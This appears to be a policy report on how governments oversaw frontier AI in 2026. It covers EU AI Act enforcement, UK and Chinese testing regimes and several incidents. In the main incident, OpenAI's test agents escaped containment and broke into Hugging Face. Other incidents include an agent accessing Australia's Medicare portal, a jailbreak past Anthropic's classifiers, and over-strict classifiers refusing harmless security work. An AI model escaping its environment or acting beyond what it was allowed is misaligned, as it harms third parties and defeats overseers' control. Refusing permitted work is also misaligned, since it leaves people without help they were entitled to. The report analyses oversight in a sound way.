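The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks but gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice provides that detail, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Companies that do not sign must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

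Under the code's safety chapter, each signatory should set out in advance which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds them. The company sends the AI Office a report on each new model at about the time of release, and in most cases it must also bring in independent outside evaluators. A first report on a serious incident is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. California gives developers 15 days in most cases.

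The developer usually chooses the outside evaluators, so Weil's warning about companies that hire their own referees applies here too. But unlike under the White House accord, the evaluators' findings should reach a public body. An official who reads that an evaluator had two days with a model, or could not test it without its safeguards, can ask the company why.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office could already talk to developers before August 2026, and the Act already bound them, but the Commission could not punish a company that refused to cooperate. Now it has five powers:

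| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to check whether a provider is complying |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require safeguards (Article 93) | When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate |
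| Fine the provider (Article 101) | When the provider breaks the rules, or refuses one of the demands above, intentionally or through negligence |

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission "may request" safeguards or a recall under the European Commission's *Article 93*, and a company can be fined for ignoring such a request, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

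The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be over €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself. This avoids a problem with the EU's privacy law, which regulators in 27 countries enforce at different speeds, some without enough staff.

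On paper, these powers cover all four grades of oversight. They are weakest on timing, because developers do not need EU approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model due out in three weeks could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It may already know about the model from the two-week notification. It can ask for the developer's test results and, if those are not enough, consult the board of national representatives, set a deadline for access, run its own tests and then require safeguards. The developer could release the model long before the last step. The Commission could then withdraw it from the European market, but people elsewhere would still have it, and these articles do not let the Commission halt training in another country.

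The European Commission also prefers to start by talking to developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they do not suffice. Developers may be franker with officials who are not about to fine them, and talks can start before a model is finished. The Commission can also make promises from these talks legally binding, as it does in competition cases. The drawback, as in Washington, is that outsiders cannot see what officials asked for or what they settled for. But European officials, unlike American ones, have a legal power they can use if a developer gives an evasive answer.

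### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

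The larger of the two sets was about copyright. It went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked them to provide the summary and explain how they follow copyright law.

The other set, about safety and security, went to some of the most advanced developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes what it covered:

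- how the company protects its models and data centers, including against theft of a model by another AI system;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators;
- what it does about the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Asking what happened to outside testers' recommendations is more revealing than asking whether outsiders tested the model, because a company can truthfully announce a test even if it ignored all of the recommendations.

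The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI products that the AI Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, a company can be fined up to 3% of turnover for ignoring a request, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen said that some leading developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so the lack of a letter does not mean that officials were satisfied with a company or had overlooked it.

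The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by early November the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analyzing their answers. The office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

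A request for information is an early step, and Virkkunen said in November that investigations could follow. Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives some idea of the likely pace. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. A lack of fines by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office is timid. Failure to evaluate a model or open a case by late 2027 would be stronger evidence.

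### Who does the work in Brussels

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people. These figures may describe the same team at different times, or partly overlapping teams, but either way about 40 people have to monitor every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

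Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, which suits the incidents of 2026 better than biological risks. Christoph thinks the office has far too few resources for its task. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has meanwhile expanded the office's job to include supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model.

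A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model poses a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. These powers let people outside the Commission raise an alarm if officials are slow or under political pressure. But the panel has little track record. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations.

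European officials have more experience writing rules for frontier models than testing them. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed members of the European Parliament because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, though it was not required to. In July, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the EU still relied on negotiated access to American models. The Commission can now demand access but is still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also sought contractors to help evaluate AI agents.

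### The United Kingdom

Britain began with testing when its government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has reported funding of about £66 million a year. It employs more than 100 technical staff, including researchers who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some testers may be examining their former colleagues' work.

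UK AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. No law requires a company to hand over a model, give testers enough time or fix the problems they find.

The institute has still produced some of the most informative public tests of dangerous abilities. In one, a model must carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Unlike short exercises that test whether a model knows a particular trick, this test shows whether it can keep a plan going after something fails.

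In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the rise from three to six could be luck. But the results are still strong evidence that a model can sometimes complete the whole attack without help. It is less clear how they apply to real companies. The simulated network had no security staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

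This is better evidence of skill than anything the EU has published so far, and the institute did not have to rely on the developer's account of the danger. In September it also published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it has access to models from at least two of the leading American companies.

Developers have changed some of their safeguards because of UK AISI's work. In September 2025 Anthropic said UK AISI and CAISI had found ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and that one of these led it to restructure its safeguards. OpenAI said the same month that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in similar protections, and that it had fixed some of them. Both accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in seeming responsive. Neither describes a company delaying a release because British officials objected.

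In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The government has not turned that promise into law, and ministers have instead defended regulating AI at the point of use.

A law could require developers to give UK AISI access, but it might also make them less open with the institute. At present an engineer can show its testers an embarrassing weakness without fearing a fine. If the same testers could recommend penalties, company lawyers would probably want to approve each conversation first. Parliament could reduce that problem by giving a separate regulator the power to punish, much as countries often separate air crash investigation from airline licensing.

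### China

Of the major AI powers, China has the strictest controls on AI before release. Its central rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use if the company does not offer the service to the public.

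A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general chatbots, must assess the service's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This is formally a registration, but it works more like a license, because the company applies through the CAC's local office, officials may test the model and ask for changes, and the company can launch only after the CAC accepts the filing. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Regulators can also require a company to explain its training data and algorithms.

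A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the companies have to test. It lists 31 risks, under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. The company, or an outside body that it hires, works through several steps:

1. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that cover the listed risks.
2. It draws a sample of at least 1,000 and checks that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable.
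3. It puts questions to the model that it should refuse, and checks that it refuses at least 95% of them.
4. It puts harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history and politics, and checks that the model refuses no more than 5%.

The last step is meant to stop a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss politics at all. A national standard with similar requirements replaced this document in November 2025.

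This record supports the view that a government can control AI companies. Chinese officials must by law review models before release, they use numerical tests, and companies wait for their review. But the tests mostly cover what a model says to ordinary users, so a model could pass all of them and still be able to break into a power company's network. The rules also exclude internal use, so a company can train a very capable model and run it on its own computers without registering it.

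Chinese institutions do study the more extreme risks. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and deception. People in China therefore have the skill to look for these dangers, but the published tests are not evidence that the CAC requires such testing or would hold back a model that failed. Officials may run unpublished tests, so outsiders know much more about China's control of political speech than about its control of dangerous abilities.

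### Japan, South Korea and the international bodies

Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, is meant mainly to promote the technology. The government can investigate misuse that harms people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law includes no fines. Japan also has an AI safety institute, which writes guidance and works on evaluation methods but cannot force a developer to hand over a model.

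South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks over each model's lifetime. The science ministry can demand information, inspect a company and order it to correct a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), less than a large developer would lose from bad publicity, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

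Several of these countries' testing bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and Christoph says it develops shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. The network cannot compel companies or governments to do anything, but common methods would still help because a small institute could rely on another country's tests instead of repeating them. They could also make it easier to notice when one country's testers are unusually lenient.

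The United States and China have set up a channel to discuss AI, but it does not let either government inspect the other's developers. Either government could use it to warn the other if an AI agent escaped its operator's control and attacked systems in the other country. A timely warning would depend on the developer first telling its own government.

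## What overseers did in the incidents of 2026

Several of these public bodies had to deal with real emergencies in the summer of 2026. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within a day of hearing about a weakness in one of them. Over the next two months, AI agents broke into a company's servers, got into an Australian government portal and misbehaved in Britain's own test environment. The chronology shows who noticed each problem, how long officials took to hear about it and what they then did.

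### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April to a small group of firms, so they could repair their systems before criminals had similar hacking tools. On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 was for trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was for everyone.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company told the government several times before releasing Fable and that nobody objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

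The trouble started with a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. The sequence below combines the Axios account, Anthropic's statement and the reporting of Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*:

- By June 11, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials that was about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.
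- On the morning of June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model.
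- By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It is also the clearest evidence from 2026 that a government can act in time. Officials took about a day to go from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown of a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use.

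It is less clear that the phone call caused the shutdown. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. (The firm that the press named, SK Telecom, denies any such link.)

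So part of the government had been worried for weeks, and Amazon's report may have settled an argument that was already under way. Even so, officials learned of the specific weakness through a chance remark by Amazon's head, Jassy, whose company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. If he had called a week later, they might not have learned of it until then.

### The disagreement over the evidence

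Anthropic complied but said the order was a mistake. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

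Anthropic had a very large commercial interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reader, but she was an expert speaking on the record.

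The best argument for the government is that someone might have expanded the jailbreak into a more serious one. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards keep Fable's users from the model's most dangerous abilities, so a small flaw in them is more worrying than the same flaw in a weaker model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level Mythos set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

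Anthropic's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. The company sets them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a safety margin. Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique got into this margin without reaching anything dangerous, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. If so, the finding is minor as long as people who get into the margin rarely get past it. Neither side has published evidence on how often that happens.

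In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

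These statements are hard to reconcile. If the center thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is unclear why the government shut the model down. Both accounts could be true if the center judged the model's abilities before the order and tested the safeguards only afterwards. Outsiders can't tell, because the center has not published its verdict and only Anthropic's summary is available. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations only days after Trump signed the June 2 order. If so, the center stopped publishing just before the case in which its opinion mattered most.

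Anthropic and the administration were also already in conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had labeled it a "supply chain risk". It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the government would have treated another developer the same way. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. But the government made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline when its model was already out.

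### Was the order legal?

Export controls are rules on what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for something it could previously export freely. Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review license applications, do not have to approve such letters and did not review this one.

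On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Among other things, they wanted to know:

- which technical evaluations the decision relied on, and who carried them out;
- whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard;
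- whether anyone had shown Anthropic the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem first;
- who in the administration could decide to restore access.

They asked for answers by June 26. On the day of the letter, Duncan (2026) noted in the Washington Post that the government had still not officially explained the order.

The legal doubts are serious. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. His letter covered foreign nationals from all countries, and he did not say which military use the models made possible.

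Using a chatbot also may not count as an export. If a student in Toronto asks Fable to explain a piece of code, she receives a few paragraphs of text, while the model stays on a server. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even on American soil, but the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone does not. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

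The department could answer that access lets a foreign lab copy the model by distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another system on the answers. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak, because someone can also work backwards from finished software to its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished software. A Biden administration rule would have given the department a clearer route by putting model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

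A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The legal question therefore remains open, and the power is an unreliable tool for managing emergencies because a judge might strike it down the next time an official uses it.

### The terms of return

Talks between Anthropic's engineers and the White House broke down on June 16 and then resumed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

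Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick's letter also requires the company to inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

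Officials thus got early access backed by a threat, which the June 2 executive order could not give them. Kessler made the threat explicit when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Developers still had this example in mind when the voluntary reviews began that summer.

Reactions to the outcome varied. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that there was now a process for American models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

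On August 3 five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials asking what standards and legal powers the government was using, and how a company could appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that the security concern may have been real, but feared that customers would plan around sudden shutdowns by choosing Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. They also asked which agency was responsible for what, a fair question because the Treasury had led the response to Mythos, the NSA had pushed for controls, the Commerce Department had signed the government's letter and the White House had negotiated.

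### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. This was a control incident, since nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a very capable research model that the company used only internally. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

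The first signs came long before July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behavior behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports warning signs weeks ahead. The rest of the sequence is short:

- On July 9 the attack began during an OpenAI evaluation, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.
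- On July 11 the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. Its own monitoring picked up the intrusion, and its staff ended the attack two days after detecting it.
- On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had also reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about the effects, still unaware of its own role.
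- On July 19 OpenAI began investigating an intrusion into its own internal systems.
- On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realized that the two incidents were one, as Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts.
- On July 21 OpenAI told the public.

For about ten days after the break-in, the company running the agents did not know what they had done. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the models were apparently operating online, outside the test environment, for days until someone halted them. The only public bodies that appear in the sequence of events are the police or investigators who received Hugging Face's report, and they would have been looking for an unknown hacker.

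European officials heard of OpenAI's role slightly before the public did. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. OpenAI must have done so on July 20 or 21. That was well within the five days that the EU's code of practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, if the count starts when the company understood what had happened, but a rule about prompt reporting doesn't help much while the developer itself doesn't know about the breach.

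Afterwards OpenAI ran its own inquiry. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, and the company's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2026). It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the two groups published 91 pages of their own.

That is more openness than any US law required. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. That window excluded the warning signs in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to connect the attack with its own tests. Perhaps the most important question for overseers was whether managers should have acted sooner, and for those periods the public has mainly OpenAI's own answer.

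No American agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything in July, although the incident had a victim. A month earlier, the government had shut down a product over a jailbreak with no known victim. The difference in response may have more to do with the available tools than with favoritism. Export controls, the government's strongest improvised power, restrict who may use a model, so they were poorly suited to an accident inside a lab involving a model with no outside customers.

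The government's earlier caution may have hindered the investigation of the attack. The five senators wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help with such work. A classifier that blocks harmless security questions more often, such as the one Anthropic added in June, makes this problem worse.

### Australia's Medicare portal

The Australian government learned of an intrusion into one of its own systems after a much longer delay. On June 18, an AI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The intrusion was discovered in August, and the government received notice on September 10. A hearing followed on October 6.

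The notice came 84 days after the access. Part of that delay passed before the access was discovered, which is forgivable if the monitoring was reasonable. The rest came after the discovery and lasted at least ten days and perhaps nearly six weeks. Neither California's law nor the European code would have required anyone to tell the Australian government.

A delay matters even if the agent did no damage. Until September 10, the people responsible for the portal had no reason to check what the agent had seen or whether someone malicious had got in the same way, and they could not warn patients. The hearing took place less than four weeks after the notice, so Australian institutions moved fairly fast once they knew.

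### UK AISI's own tests

Between July 25 and 28, agents in UK AISI test runs took unsanctioned actions from within the institute's own test environment. The operator whose limits failed was a public tester with probably the best technical record of any, rather than the careless company people usually picture.

A useful test of hacking ability has to give a model real tools and often has to switch off some of its safeguards. The more realistic the test, the more harm the model can do if it escapes the test environment. The risk is worth taking, but someone has to make sure the model stays contained.

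The reporting duties in the European and Californian laws fall on developers, and Britain has no frontier AI law, so other governments will mainly learn of an incident at a public tester if the tester decides to tell them. The EU is building its own secure environments for testing frontier models and will run the same risk. One set of test runs is weak evidence of how often such failures happen at UK AISI, but it does show that handing tests over to a public body won't by itself make them safe.

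### Europe's requests and the problem of unreleased models

When European Commission officials discussed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents with reporters on July 31, they were relying on what the companies chose to tell them. The Commission's new powers began on August 2. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, including to both companies, in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On October 9 Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called a meeting of the office's scientific panel. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she listed incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organizations that evaluate models.

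In October the press also reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves, starting with Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on October 14. According to Hardwareluxx, which relays the Euronews report, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate and asked about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of their models. Punto Informatico reports that the office acted on the panel's advice, but these subjects match those of the August requests, so some of the letters reported in October may be the August ones.

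The companies may have a good defense, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although it can cover tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model that was still in testing when it attacked someone. A Commission official said instead that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

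The official's reading is attractive, since a company should not escape the law just because the product that attacked people was unfinished. But the developer's duties would then begin only when its containment failed, which is too late for the most useful duty, assessing beforehand whether the containment would hold. A court might also find it strange that a model could go from outside the law to inside it without anyone having decided to sell it. If the lawyers are right, the EU would need to change the Act to cover the stage at which the worst known incidents of 2026 happened.

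As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no fine. In early November, its officials were still reading the companies' answers to the August requests.

### The American inquiries

Two American inquiries also began during or after the summer. An FTC official confirmed at the end of September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. That same month, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

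The FTC or a Senate committee could fill the gap that OpenAI left when it limited the outside review to one week. The FTC can demand internal messages from May and June, and the committee can question a manager under oath about who saw the warning signs, but neither process is quick. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Hawley's inquiry may depend on whether the new chairs want to continue it. Consumer law lets the FTC investigate whether OpenAI misled customers about its security, but Hugging Face was not deceived by OpenAI's advertising.

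### How long officials waited to hear

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When officials heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak | After the release on June 9 | Amazon's researchers, by June 11 | June 11 | At most 2 days |
| Hugging Face, the attack itself | July 11 | Hugging Face's own monitoring | By July 16 (law enforcement) | At most 5 days |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's role | July 11 | OpenAI, July 20, after an exchange with Hugging Face | July 20 or 21 (European Commission) | 9 or 10 days |
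| Medicare portal | June 18 | Discovered in August | September 10 (Australian government) | 84 days |

The table omits UK AISI's tests because the operator was itself a public body, so no company had to notify a public body.

Officials could act quickly once they were told of an incident. The US government had Fable withdrawn in a day, and Australia held its hearing within a month. When people assume that someone competent is in charge, they are partly assuming this kind of speed, and officials showed it in 2026, at least for a product with users who could be cut off.

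The other part of the assumption is that officials are watching, and here the record is poor. In every row of the table they depended on someone else to notice the problem and then to tell them. Amazon's researchers found a weakness that, on Anthropic's account, government testers had not reported before launch. (They may have seen it and thought it too minor to mention, which would support Anthropic's side of the argument.)

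Incidents that stayed secret could make oversight look better or worse than it does from the public record. NSA testers may have found dangerous flaws before a release and had them fixed, but the public wouldn't know because the government publishes nothing about its reviews. There may also have been break-ins that the developer never noticed, or noticed and didn't disclose.

Anthropic's experience suggests how easily such incidents could go unnoticed. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face breach and found three in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic had not known about these incidents before the review, and only it had the records needed to find them.

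## What official inquiries found after major accidents

Unlike outsiders studying the incidents of 2026, investigators of older disasters could question witnesses under oath and read internal memos. Their reports can therefore show who wrote a warning and how far it got. In each of the six disasters below, somebody knew of at least part of the danger beforehand. This section also covers a disaster that an official largely prevented.

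### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. A rubber ring called an O-ring was supposed to seal the joint, with a second ring as backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters, and a contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident to investigate. It is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers.

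Warnings about the space shuttle Challenger's booster joints began more than eight years before the accident. In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint was supposed to close more tightly under pressure, but it opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos that his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", but the Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

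On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, but nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. From the tenth mission onward, more than half of all flights had damage or leaking gas at the type of joint this ring sealed.

In April 1985, a ring in a different booster joint lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum engineers had predicted. NASA then imposed a "launch constraint", which is supposed to stop flights until people agree that a problem is under control. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six launches in a row. The manager of the whole shuttle program didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, and neither did the official above him who approved launches.

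That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Rogers asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed this, and Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called the closure a clerical error.

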